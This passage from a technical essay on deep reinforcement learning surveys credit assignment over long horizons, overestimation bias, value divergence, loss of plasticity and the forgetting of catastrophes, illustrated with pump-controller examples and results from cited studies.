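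That first update can make the problem look harder than it is. If the agent follows the same path in every episode, later updates are much larger, and the value ten steps back reaches half its final size after a little over 100 episodes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat the fixed path as a special case. Their argument applies to agents whose paths vary because of exploration or chance, so no single path is repeated often enough.

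RUDDER trains an LSTM, a neural network that retains information as it reads a sequence, to predict after each step the total reward of the episode. The change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step. If a pump controller closes an oil valve and the predicted total falls from 100 to 40, the controller receives −60 immediately instead of a penalty much later. A final correction makes the new rewards add up to the original total, so the best policy stays the same. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward would be zero at every step, and the agent could judge an action by its average immediate reward.

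Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, the agent could run away from a bomb and collect small rewards on the way, or first approach it and defuse it. Defusing the bomb gave a reward of 1,000 with a probability of one half, but only at the end of the episode. RUDDER needed fewer episodes to learn than Q-learning with traces at every delay tested, and its advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

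They then added RUDDER to PPO and trained it on 52 Atari games. It finished with a higher average score than PPO alone on 29 games and a lower one on 23. The improvement was much clearer on four games that they selected for their delayed rewards:

| Game | Frames from action to reward | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
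| Seaquest | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

These scores are averages over only three training runs per game. The LSTM adds training time and has trouble with very long sequences, so the Atari experiments divided each episode into stretches of 500 frames. The LSTM's prediction errors can also create misleading rewards.

The best predictor of an outcome may not be its cause. A vibration alarm predicts a pump failure better than a missed oil change weeks earlier does, so an LSTM could base its prediction on the alarm and assign the blame to whatever the controller did at that moment. RUDDER reduces this risk by giving the LSTM mainly the changes between successive steps, which makes it less likely to miss the original cause. RUDDER still has to learn from completed episodes, and it cannot connect a missed oil change with a failure if the records contain no failures.

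### Reaching the end and acting well on the way

Policy-gradient methods also struggle when damage accumulates slowly. In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) trained PPO agents to plan a simulated bricklayer's career from age 16 to 65. Each year, the agent divided its time among seven activities and chose how much effort to put in. The most rewarding activity also did the most damage to the knees. The career ended early if that activity made up less than 15% of the work over five years.

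Maass and Janzen evaluated separately whether an agent reached the end of the career and how well it had preserved the knees by then. PPO failed to reach the end. Across 20 training runs, the average career ended at age 27.8, and every test career ended because the agent did too little of the main activity. Maass and Janzen had set γ to 1, so rewards in later years counted as much as those in earlier years.

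Next, Maass and Janzen let training continue past that point and replaced the early end with a yearly penalty. The average career ended even earlier, at 24.7, and the agents tended to abandon the main activity. Maass and Janzen attribute this to the form of the penalty, which did not steer training toward any steady share of that work. When they instead fixed the division of time in advance and let the agent choose only the effort, all ten runs reached 65.

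In eight of those ten runs, the agent still wore out the knees. It worked at full effort from the start and cut back only as the damage grew. These runs had a final joint preservation score of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 for a solution that Maass and Janzen calculated backward from the end of the career. In all eight, the agent settled on starting at full effort within the first 1% of training. Training on careers of 13, 20, 30 or 49 years led to the same score, so a longer horizon did not correct the early choice. When Maass and Janzen started the agents at low effort, four of ten runs escaped the pattern instead of two.

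A second simulation, of a 20-season basketball career, showed the same two failures, although only four of ten runs settled on the most damaging pattern. Both simulations use the same code, so this is weaker support than an independent replication would be. The agents also could not see the accumulated damage or how they had recently divided their time, while the calculated solution used the full state. Some of the failure may therefore come from missing information rather than poor credit assignment.

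A pump that is still running at the end of a plant controller's year-long trial may be close to failure, and engineers could not tell this from the year's total output. They would have to measure wear separately, and a controller that cannot observe wear has little chance of learning to limit it.

The same question arises in training language-model agents, which may take more than 100 turns before they receive a single reward for success or failure. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that methods which score only the whole episode give the same penalty to a wrong tool call on the third turn and to each of the dozens of correct actions that follow.

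## Errors that build up along the chain

As a reward's value moves back through a long chain of decisions, the network's errors move back with it. The max in the training target tends to select estimates that are too high, so random errors don't partly cancel as they would if high and low estimates counted equally.

### The largest of several noisy estimates

Suppose four actions in the next state are each worth exactly 5, and the network estimates them at 4.6, 5.9, 5.2 and 4.3. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses the largest, 5.9. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 4 estimates is too high by 1.03 on average, and the largest of 25 by 1.97. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) call this maximization bias and describe a feedback loop in which an overestimate in one state enters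 the targets for the states before it.

The bias is largest when the actions are about equally good. If two actions have equal value and their estimates are equally noisy, the maximum is too high by 0.56 standard deviations of the noise on average. If one action is better by three standard deviations, the excess falls below 0.01, because the better action nearly always has the higher estimate. Long sequences tend to make the bias large, since early actions can differ very little in value, as the two actions at the start of a long combination lock do.

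To see how the bias accumulates, suppose that each new target adds an average error of b. The error in a value k steps before the end is then

eₖ = b + γeₖ₋₁

because the target contains its own bias and the discounted error of the next state's value. Starting from an error of 0 at the end, the error after H steps is

b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1)) = b(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)

In a long chain, the accumulated error approaches b/(1−γ). Without discounting, the sum has H equal terms, so the error is bH. With γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.01 per step grows to nearly 1, the size of the whole reward in the combination lock. With γ = 0.999, it can grow to 10. The formula assumes a fixed bias, but a neural network's values can also grow without limit.

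The bias changes the agent's choices only when it differs between actions, as it usually does. A pump might have two equally good operating modes, one with 25 settings and the other with 4. If the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the targets are too high by about 0.20 per step in the first mode and about 0.10 in the second. Over a horizon of 100 steps, the difference can add up to about 9 units, so the agent prefers the mode with more settings.

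### Double DQN and its successor

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of Q-values and trains them on different experience. One set picks the action that looks best in the next state, and the other supplies that action's value:

r + γ Q₂(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a′)

In the example with four equal actions, the first set might pick the second action because its estimate for that action is 0.9 too high. The second set's error for that action is as likely to be negative as positive, so the target is right on average. If the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate, because the first set sometimes picks a worse action and the target then uses that action's lower value.

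Double DQN, from 2016, uses the main network to pick the action and the target network to evaluate it, which avoids training a second network. Since the target network is an older copy of the main one, the two share many errors. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the remaining overestimation by comparing the predicted values with the returns that the agent went on to collect. Double DQN overestimated returns in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except *Montezuma's Revenge*.

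Deep Double Q-learning trains two sets of Q-values that share most of one network but have separate output layers. Each set learns from its own random batches and uses the other set to evaluate actions in its targets. In five runs per game, the method scored higher than Double DQN on 47 of the 57 games and reduced overestimation on 42. Its aggregate score, an average over the middle half of the results, was 31% higher, although it made half as many updates to the network.

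Reducing overestimation did not always improve play. When Nagarajan and colleagues used two completely separate networks, the values were often too low, and the aggregate gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates further and substantially reduced the scores in a test on 11 games. Separating the two estimates also takes away data and shared learning that each needs.

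Double Q-learning does not shorten the chain. If the network fits its targets imperfectly, its errors still pass back from state to state, whether or not the max operator caused them.

### A lock with up to 4,096 states

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using combination locks with 256 to 4,096 states. The agent received −1 at every step until it reached the goal, with no discounting, so the correct value of a state was minus the number of steps remaining. The network saw each state as a binary number. The states were numbered in a random order, so the network couldn't tell from the numbers which states were neighbours and had to memorize the right action in every state.

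The researchers removed the exploration problem by giving the agents recorded data that covered every state and both actions equally. They compared a one-step DQN with one that used 64-step returns. With 64-step returns, value reaches the start of a 4,096-state lock through 64 bootstraps instead of about 4,096. Both agents used double Q-learning and networks of the same size, and both trained for 5 million updates.

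The one-step agent's success rate fell faster as the lock grew. The two agents had similar TD errors, but the one-step agent had much larger Q errors, which are the gaps between its estimates and the true values. Its Q errors also grew with distance from the goal, as the formula for accumulated bias predicts.

Those errors are largest in the first state of this lock, where precision matters most. The right action there is worth only 1 more than the wrong one, because a mistake adds only one step. With 4,096 states, the values are around −4,100, so an error of one part in four thousand can make the wrong action look better.

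Park and colleagues then tried larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network. None of these changes helped the one-step agent much, while the 64-step agent did far better with the default network. They acknowledge that some untried combination, such as a much larger network with a very low learning rate, might still succeed, but they claim that one-step learning needs an impractical amount of computing and tuning as the horizon grows.

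Some of the 64-step agent's success may also come from data that made the actions easier to rank. Each of its recorded segments contained either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones, so a later mistake never counted against a right first action. A run of 64 wrong actions also loses 64 steps rather than one, which widens the apparent gap between right and wrong actions in the first state from 1 to 64. The one-step agent did not have this advantage, but it was trained on the data that suited it best. It performed worse when the researchers trained it on the 64-step segments.

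### Why a low loss proves little

TD errors of similar size can produce very different Q errors, depending on whether they add up or cancel along the chain. Suppose that every estimate in an undiscounted 512-state lock is 0.1 above its target. The average squared TD error is 0.01, which looks negligible beside values in the hundreds. But each target already contains the error of the next state, so the estimate for the first state is too high by about 51. If the errors were random in sign, they would mostly cancel, and the typical error in the first state would be about 2.3.

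In ordinary supervised learning, the targets come from the data, so an error on one example never affects the target for another. An engineer used to that setting may treat a DQN's low training loss as stronger evidence of accuracy than it is.

A better check compares predictions with outcomes, as Nagarajan and colleagues did. If a pump controller's Q-values predict 900 units of future reward and test runs from the same states yield 600, the values are wrong no matter how low the loss is. The test runs should include states many steps before the outcome, where accumulated errors are largest. This check works for ordinary output but can miss rare disasters. If a disaster happens once in a thousand runs, a hundred test runs have about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the average return will look fine.

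### A billion recorded transitions

Park and colleagues next asked whether more data would solve the problem. They used four simulated robotics tasks, in which the agent had to learn from recordings and received a reward only for reaching a goal. In three of the tasks, a robot arm had to arrange eight cubes, or press buttons to solve a light puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. The recordings came from scripts that moved random cubes, pressed random buttons or walked to random places. They contained up to a billion transitions, a thousand times more than usual in this kind of research.

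The robots' movements are continuous, so the researchers used methods related to DQN. The main one-step method, SAC+BC, uses one network to estimate Q-values and another to propose actions. Training keeps the proposals close to the recorded actions, partly because Q-values can be far too high for unrecorded ones. The n-step version differed only in its targets, which spanned 25 steps in the puzzles and 50 in the other tasks.

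The researchers also introduced a two-level method called SHARSA. The upper level generates 32 candidate intermediate goals that resemble the recordings, such as positions to reach within the next 50 steps, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. These Q-values describe what the recorded behaviour went on to achieve, so their targets need no max. The lower level chooses movements towards the goal by imitating recorded ones. A variant, double SHARSA, also uses Q-values to choose among candidate movements.

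The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent reached its goal, averaged over four training runs.

| Task | Transitions | One-step | n-step | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 21 | 16 |
| 20-button puzzle | 1 billion | 16 | 71 | 96 | 98 |
| 24-button puzzle | 1 billion | 16 | 36 | 71 | 72 |
| Humanoid maze | 100 million | 36 | 91 | 53 | 68 |

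On the 20-button puzzle, the one-step method scored 17% with a million transitions and 16% with a billion. With a billion, it usually reached one of the five test goals and never the other four. Making the networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training, did not solve the problem. Using ten Q-networks instead of two, or training five times as long, did not solve it either. Several of these changes helped in the maze, but none worked across all four tasks.

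The same one-step methods generally did well on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons when trained on data from the same scripts. Park and colleagues conclude that the data were adequate and that the longer horizon caused the failures. Their robotics results support this less firmly than the lock results do, because adding cubes and buttons also complicates the task in other ways. Going from 16 buttons to 24, for example, raises the number of possible light patterns from about 65,000 to nearly 17 million.

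The n-step results are stronger evidence about the horizon, since the network and the task stayed the same. Longer targets raised success from 16% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze. They made no difference on the cubes, where a two-level method that only imitated the recordings, without Q-values, reached 27%, slightly more than SHARSA. The improvement on that task seems to have come from dividing the work into stages. Park and colleagues explain that even with perfect Q-values, a policy has to learn which movement suits each combination of state and goal, and this becomes harder as the goal gets further away.

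No method mastered all four tasks. On the 24-button puzzle, every method failed on the same one of the five test goals, even with a billion transitions. More data could also make results worse. SHARSA's success rate on the cubes fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion. SHARSA and the n-step methods also assume that the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible over short stretches, which may not be true of an operator's logs.

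A fixed n does not remove the accumulation either. If each bootstrap adds a bias of b, n-step targets reduce the total bias over H undiscounted steps from bH to about bH/n. With n = 64, a lock of 262,144 states again needs 4,096 bootstraps. In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park likewise says that current remedies reduce the problem only by a constant factor. Park believes that Q-learning in its current form does not scale to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions.

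### Valuing several actions as one

Action chunking shortens the chain by treating a sequence of h actions as a single decision. The network estimates the value of the whole chunk, with the target

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) rₕ₋₁ + γ^h Q(sₕ, next chunk)

With an n-step return, a later mistake in the recording lowers the estimated value of the first action. When values are assigned to whole chunks of actions instead, the mistake lowers only the value of that sequence, not of others that start with the same action.

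*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) explains that chunking reduces the accumulation factor from 1/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γ^h). With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and chunks of h = 10 actions, the factor falls from 100 to about 10.5. A bias of 0.01 per update would then add up to about 0.1 instead of 1.

The benefit is smaller if the errors are random and average to zero. For that case, Song and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of one-step learning is at most σ²/(1−γ²), where σ² is an upper bound on the mean squared noise in each update. With γ = 0.99, the typical error is at most about 7σ, and ten-step chunks lower this limit to about 2.3σ. The proof uses a simplified, linear form of the update, so it leaves out the bias that the max creates.

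Both comparisons assume that the network can value a chunk as accurately as a single action. This is a strong assumption for an ordinary DQN, which has one output per action and would need more than a million outputs to cover every chunk of ten when there are four actions. Taking the max over so many chunks would also increase overestimation, since the largest of a million independent estimates with unit noise is too high by almost 5 on average. Practical versions therefore use a separate network to propose a few chunks that resemble the recordings.

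Committing to several actions also prevents the agent from reacting to what happens in the meantime. This does no harm in the combination lock, where every action has a predictable result, but it can when controlling a less predictable system such as a pump. Suppose that each hour brings a 1% chance of a fault that destroys the pump unless the controller stops it within the hour. A controller that decides every hour can respond each time. One that has committed to ten hours of running will miss any fault that starts in the first nine, which happens in about 9% of chunks. Correct chunk values would include this risk but not remove it, so the best chunked policy can never be better than the best policy that decides at every step.

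Chunk-Guided Q-Learning tries to keep the advantages of both one-step and chunked learning. It trains one network on chunks and another on single actions, with a penalty that pulls the single-action values toward the chunk values. Only the single-action policy controls the system, so it can respond at every step. In a small grid world with artificial noise in the targets, one-step learning had large errors far from the goal. Chunked learning spread value quickly but left lasting errors in between, and the combined method had the lowest error. On longer simulated robotics tasks, the combined method often outperformed the other two.

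The penalty is stronger when the chunk value is above the single-action value than when it is below. Song and colleagues chose this asymmetry because chunk values tend to be too low when an agent needs to react. It could be harmful in a dangerous system. If the chunk network overrates a risky sequence because the recordings contain no failures, the penalty passes that overestimate on to the policy in control.

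### Learning without a long chain

Some methods avoid bootstrapping, so no estimate enters the training target for another. Park and colleagues tested one of them, contrastive reinforcement learning, on their robotics tasks. It trains a network to distinguish states that followed an action in the recordings from states picked at random. The network's score indicates how likely an action is to lead to a given goal. With 100 million transitions, this method reached 76% in the maze, compared with 36% for one-step learning, although its four runs varied widely. It failed completely on the cubes and reached only 19% and 12% on the two puzzles with a billion transitions. One likely reason is that it measures where the recorded behaviour leads, and random button presses seldom lead to a solution.

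*Q-learning is not yet scalable* suggests three other directions. One is to learn a model that predicts the next state and train a policy-gradient method inside it. Learning the model is ordinary supervised learning, so the bootstrapping problem does not arise, but the model's prediction errors can still build up over a long simulated run. Another is quasimetric reinforcement learning, which estimates distances between states. A third is to add more levels to methods such as SHARSA, so that the number of bootstraps stays small however long the task becomes. The essay presents these as open research questions and reports no results for them on tasks of the same difficulty.

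It also points out that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning did not depend on one-step Q-learning. AlphaGo used search to play the board game Go, OpenAI Five used PPO to play the video game *Dota 2*, and training for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods. These methods can use longer stretches of fresh experience to estimate values, but the estimates are noisier. The comparison is only suggestive, because new experience is much easier to generate with games and language models than with a physical plant.

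### Reasons to doubt that long horizons are hopeless

The accumulation formula depends on b, the error that each target adds, and b can reach zero even in a long task. With a separate table entry for each state and action, repeated updates can remove the error completely, as in Murphy's three-state chain. Park and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2021 and 2024 that also suggests length alone need not make a task much harder. For problems small enough for a table, with a fixed limit on the total reward per episode, theorists have found algorithms whose data requirements grow only with the logarithm of the horizon, so doubling the number of steps adds a small amount to the data needed instead of multiplying it. These algorithms keep counts of what they have tried, and Park and colleagues leave open whether deep networks can achieve anything similar.

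DQN has also outperformed policy-gradient methods on some sequences of decisions. In *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared DQN with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C. They trained agents to carry out 135 desktop tasks, such as copying text or managing files, through key presses and mouse actions. Ninety tasks needed fewer than eight actions, and 45 needed eight or more. The table shows each agent's reward as a percentage of the normalized maximum, and the share of the required actions it carried out on the longer tasks.

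| Method | Reward, under 8 actions | Reward, 8 or more | Required actions done, 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 92 | 61 | 73 |
| PPO | 86 | 12 | 42 |
| A2C | 71 | 2 | 13 |

DQN lost about a third of its reward on the longer tasks, while PPO lost most of its own. A2C took few actions on those tasks, but they were usually correct, which suggests that it often stopped too early. These results are evidence against a general rule that policy-gradient methods handle longer tasks better.

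However, the training in this study avoided much of the difficulty of delayed reward. Dong and colleagues knew the correct sequence for each task and rewarded the agent at every step for following it, with a bonus for several correct actions in a row. Without that bonus, DQN's overall reward fell from 90% to 72%. The agents also trained on the same 135 tasks used for testing, with placeholder images instead of real screenshots.

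The tasks were also short, with episodes of at most 100 steps, and a task of eight or more actions counted as hard. Over eight undiscounted steps, a bias of b per step can add up to 8b, compared with 256b in the shortest lock that Park and colleagues tested and 4,096b in the longest.

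## Unstable values and forgotten disasters

The formula for accumulated errors assumes that each target adds a fixed bias. In a neural network, an error can also amplify itself, because states share weights and updating the value of one state can change the value of the next, which is part of the target. Because of these shared weights, updates for ordinary states can also gradually overwrite the values that kept the agent away from an accident it had learned to avoid.

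### Two states and one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) explains the feedback with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997). The example has two states. The first leads to the second, which mostly leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both states are worth 0. A single weight w determines both estimated values, which are w for the first state and 2w for the second.

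An update for the first state has the target 0 + γ × 2w. The TD error is therefore 2γw − w, and the update changes the weight by

Δw = η(2γ − 1)w

With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate η of 0.1, w grows by about 10% per update. Starting from 1, it passes 11,000 after 100 updates, although the agent has never received a reward. Each update moves the first state's value toward its target but moves the target almost twice as far in the same direction, so the TD error grows as well.

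Updates for the second state pull w back down, but only weakly. The target there is 1% below the current value, and each update shrinks w by about 0.4%, so it takes 24 of them to cancel one update for the first state. An agent that learns from states in proportion to how often it visits them makes enough of these corrections, because it spends most of its time in the second state. If the training program samples both states equally often, w keeps growing.

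This failure comes from combining function approximation (here, the shared weight), bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the deadly triad. The example converges if any one of the three is missing. If each state's value had its own entry in a table, updating the first would not change the second. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed return of 0. With on-policy data, the second state would receive enough updates.

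A DQN has all three ingredients, and its target network does not remove the problem. In the example, a frozen copy of the weight, w⁻, gives the first state a fixed target of 1.98w⁻. If training reaches that target before each refresh, the weight nearly doubles between refreshes. It grows more slowly than it would if it rose by a tenth at every update, but it still grows without limit.

Van Hasselt and colleagues made the example converge by adding a second adjustable number, u, so that the two estimates became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values at first seemed to diverge, then returned to 0. A deep network has far more adjustable numbers, so the example was not enough to tell whether real DQNs diverge.

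### 336 versions of DQN

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 versions of DQN on each of 57 Atari games, with three runs of about 20 million frames per version. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true Q-value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. They called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence.

Plain Q-learning, which computes its targets with the same network it is training, produced such impossible values in 61% of runs. An "inverse double" variant used the target network to pick the next action and the main network to value it. This reduces overestimation but does not keep the values fixed, and 33% of its runs showed soft divergence. The two variants that used the target network to value the next action, including Double DQN, were the most stable.

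No run diverged without limit. Estimates often climbed above a million and then fell back below 100, much as they did in the modified two-state example. The other design choices also mattered, as the shares of runs with soft divergence show:

| Change | Plain Q-learning | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| From one-step to 10-step returns | 94% to 21% | also fell |
| From the smallest to larger networks | 53% to 67% | about 10% throughout |
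| From uniform to strongly prioritized replay | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |

Longer returns helped because they rely less on bootstrapping. Prioritized replay increased instability, probably because it moves the training data further from what the current policy would encounter. The researchers expected larger networks to behave more like tables and were surprised that they did not, though larger networks still played better.

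Runs with impossible value estimates usually scored poorly, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well because those estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The best single version even used plain Q-learning, with 10-step returns and uniform replay.

The fact that the values recover is less reassuring for a physical system than for a game, because a pump controller would still be choosing actions by its estimates while they climbed to a million and came back. Engineers can use the calculation behind the limit of 100 as a simple alarm. If the hourly reward lies between −1,000 and 1 and γ is 0.99, any Q-value above 100 or below −100,000 must be wrong, although the alarm would miss every error inside that range.

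### Training without a full target network

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* that deep Q-learning "remains notoriously unstable". They attribute this to three interacting causes: bias from bootstrapping, noisy estimates that change which action looks best, and weights that spike when the program reuses its data heavily. Researchers now have better tools against these problems than they had in 2018, and some make the target network unnecessary.

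One of them is layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a layer's outputs for each input so that they average 0 and have a standard size. In the two-state example, the estimate for the second state moves too far because its input is twice as large, and normalization limits such differences. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) proved that a network with layer normalization and a small penalty on large weights converges without a target network or replay buffer, even with off-policy data.

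The theorem requires a wide enough normalized layer, bounded weights, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and data from a fixed distribution. The last condition does not hold while an agent's policy is changing. The proof also guarantees only that the values settle, and those values can be wrong.

Gallici and colleagues confirmed the effect on Baird's counterexample, a small problem that Leemon Baird designed in 1995 to make values diverge. Layer normalization produced most of the effect there. Their simplified DQN, called PQN, replaces the replay buffer with many copies of the environment running in parallel. It reached human level in 40 of 57 Atari games and matched the median score of Rainbow, a more elaborate version of DQN, about 50 times faster. It did badly mainly on games that are hard to explore.

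Parallel copies are easy to run in a simulator, but a plant has only one of each machine. Dropping the buffer doesn't work either. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) tested DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a relative of DQN for continuous actions, with each transition discarded after one use. None of them learned stably, even after tuning.

Other methods keep part of the old design. *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* (Vincent, Tripathi et al., 2026) freezes a copy of only the last layer and shares the rest of the network. This saves memory and narrows the performance gap between training with and without a target network. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) rescales the weights to a fixed length after every update. Its network also expresses each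 Q-value as a set of probabilities over a fixed range of returns, so even a wrong estimate stays within that range. Built on SAC, the network achieved the best results of its time on 57 simulated control tasks.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity when further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialized network. Reinforcement learning is prone to this because the data and the targets keep changing even if the task stays the same.

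*SingularClip* (2026) describes "dormant" units in such networks that respond to almost no input, so training no longer changes their weights. It also describes training programs that carry over running averages from old data and apply them to new data they don't suit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 100 initial steps of excessive updating impaired a SAC agent for hundreds of thousands of steps afterwards. Maheshwari and colleagues note that no proposed cause explains all cases. The problem isn't limited to Q-learning either. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) study it in PPO in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*.

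Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, compared this problem with unstable values. They trained SAC on three simulated walking and running tasks and added noise to the sensor readings or the actions. To measure plasticity, they trained the network to match its own outputs with small random changes added, and recorded how much of the gap a fixed amount of training closed.

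On the four-legged running task, strong sensor noise made plain SAC's Q-values diverge, and training did not recover, unlike in the Atari experiments. Bordne and Biedenkapp concluded that unstable values were the more serious danger, because loss of plasticity tended to cause only gradual declines. Layer normalization mostly prevented the divergence but did not stop some loss of plasticity. Resetting the network's weights every 200,000 steps and relearning from the replay buffer protected against both problems. Combining resets with layer normalization worked less well than resets alone at every noise level. On the easiest task, noise even helped preserve plasticity, so these results may not carry over to a particular plant.

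Resetting a network while a system is operating puts a network with random weights in control. AltNet avoids this by using two networks. One acts while the other learns from the shared buffer, and they swap roles at each reset, so the newly reset network trains before it acts again. On simulated control tasks, AltNet's average performance over training was about 38% higher than plain SAC's and 12% higher than with ordinary resets, without the sudden drops.

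However, a reset network learns only from what the buffer contains. If the buffer has already discarded the records of an accident, the network has no examples of it.

### How a good policy loses its bad examples

A deep Q-network can forget what it learned about accidents after it learns to avoid them. A policy that avoids accidents produces no new examples of them, and the old examples eventually leave the replay buffer. A controller that makes 20 decisions a second fills a buffer of a million transitions in about 14 hours, so the record of an accident on its first morning is gone by the next day. Every update for an ordinary state can then shift the network's values for dangerous states, with no training examples left to correct them. A table would keep those values until the agent returned to the dangerous states, because each update changes only one entry.

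Keeping all past experience slows this forgetting but does not prevent it. If one transition in a million shows the accident, a random batch of 32 includes it about once in 31,000 updates. Once the example is gone, a larger penalty does not help, because the penalty affects training only through the transitions that contain it. Networks can forget successes in the same way. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) points out that when rewards are sparse, the many new transitions without reward push the targets toward zero and overwrite what a network learned from demonstrations.

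In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on perpendicular parking for 500,000 steps and then on three other layouts in turn. PPO, which discards its data after a few updates, quickly lost the first skill. SAC, which kept the latest million transitions in a buffer, retained the skill until about step 1.25 million. At that point, about a quarter of the buffer still came from perpendicular parking.

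When Nolle and colleagues mixed the layouts throughout training, each method did about as well on every layout as it had when trained on that layout alone, so the network had enough capacity to learn all four skills. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It helped PPO only a little, reducing the average loss in success rate on earlier layouts from 90 percentage points to 76 with the best settings tested.

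### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) introduces a toy problem called Adventure Seeker to show how a DQN forgets disasters. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise, and gives a reward equal to the player's height. Going past either edge is fatal. The solution is to climb to a safe point and move back down whenever the player is above it.

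The DQN soon learned to do this. With further training, its policy collapsed to always moving right, which took the player over the edge. The reward rises all the way to the cliff, so once the falls no longer influenced training, the data contained no evidence against moving further right. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a simulated cart, a perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

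Lipton and colleagues' remedy adds a second network, the fear model. It estimates F(s), the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program puts the states just before it into a permanent danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, and the DQN's target becomes

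r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the size of the penalty and rises gradually from 0 at the start of training. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and no single step could pay more than 1. A state with F = 0.5 therefore cost as much as 20 steps at the very top of the hill could earn.

With a fear radius of 5, all Adventure Seeker agents stopped dying within 14 episodes. Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. With a shorter radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed often, because their fear model reacted only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole.

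The Atari results were mixed on safety. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe in three games. Rewards rose in all three. Agents lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* they lost lives about as often as before. In *Freeway*, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, so the improvement shows faster learning rather than better memory.

### What the λε bound guarantees

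An added penalty could make an agent too cautious to perform its task. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the lost reward when rewards are between 0 and 1. If the best policy without the penalty is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, the best policy with the fear penalty has an average reward per step at most λε lower.

The original best policy would incur at most λε in penalties. The best policy under the penalty must get at least as much reward after penalties as the original policy would, and removing the penalties can only raise its reward.

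With λ = 0.5, the value used in the Atari experiments, and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, the same ε allows a loss of up to 0.4 per step, which is 40% of the largest possible reward. The guarantee is therefore useful under a strong penalty only if good operation almost never passes near danger. A reactor that is most productive close to its pressure limit would not meet this condition.

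The bound also assumes an accurate fear model. A second theorem covers imperfect models and shows that the added loss shrinks as the model gets more data. Training the model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states also inflates its risk scores. Suppose one state in 1,000 precedes a catastrophe and a particular state has a true risk of 1%. A model fitted perfectly to the balanced sample would give that state a score of about 0.91. F is therefore better treated as a cautious warning score than as a probability.

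The theorems concern the best policy under the penalty, and they do not show that a DQN will find that policy or keep it. The evidence for that comes from the experiments. The method also requires catastrophes to happen and someone to recognize them afterward. A few fatal episodes do no harm on a simulated hill, but they could in a real safety-critical system.

### High reward with fading knowledge of danger

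An agent can stop recognizing danger long before it has an accident. *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tracks this process in DQN agents. It measures how critical a state is by the variance of the state's Q-values across actions. If four actions have Q-values of 9, 9, −1 and −1, the variance is 25. If all four have a Q-value of 9, the variance is 0, and the choice of action appears not to matter.

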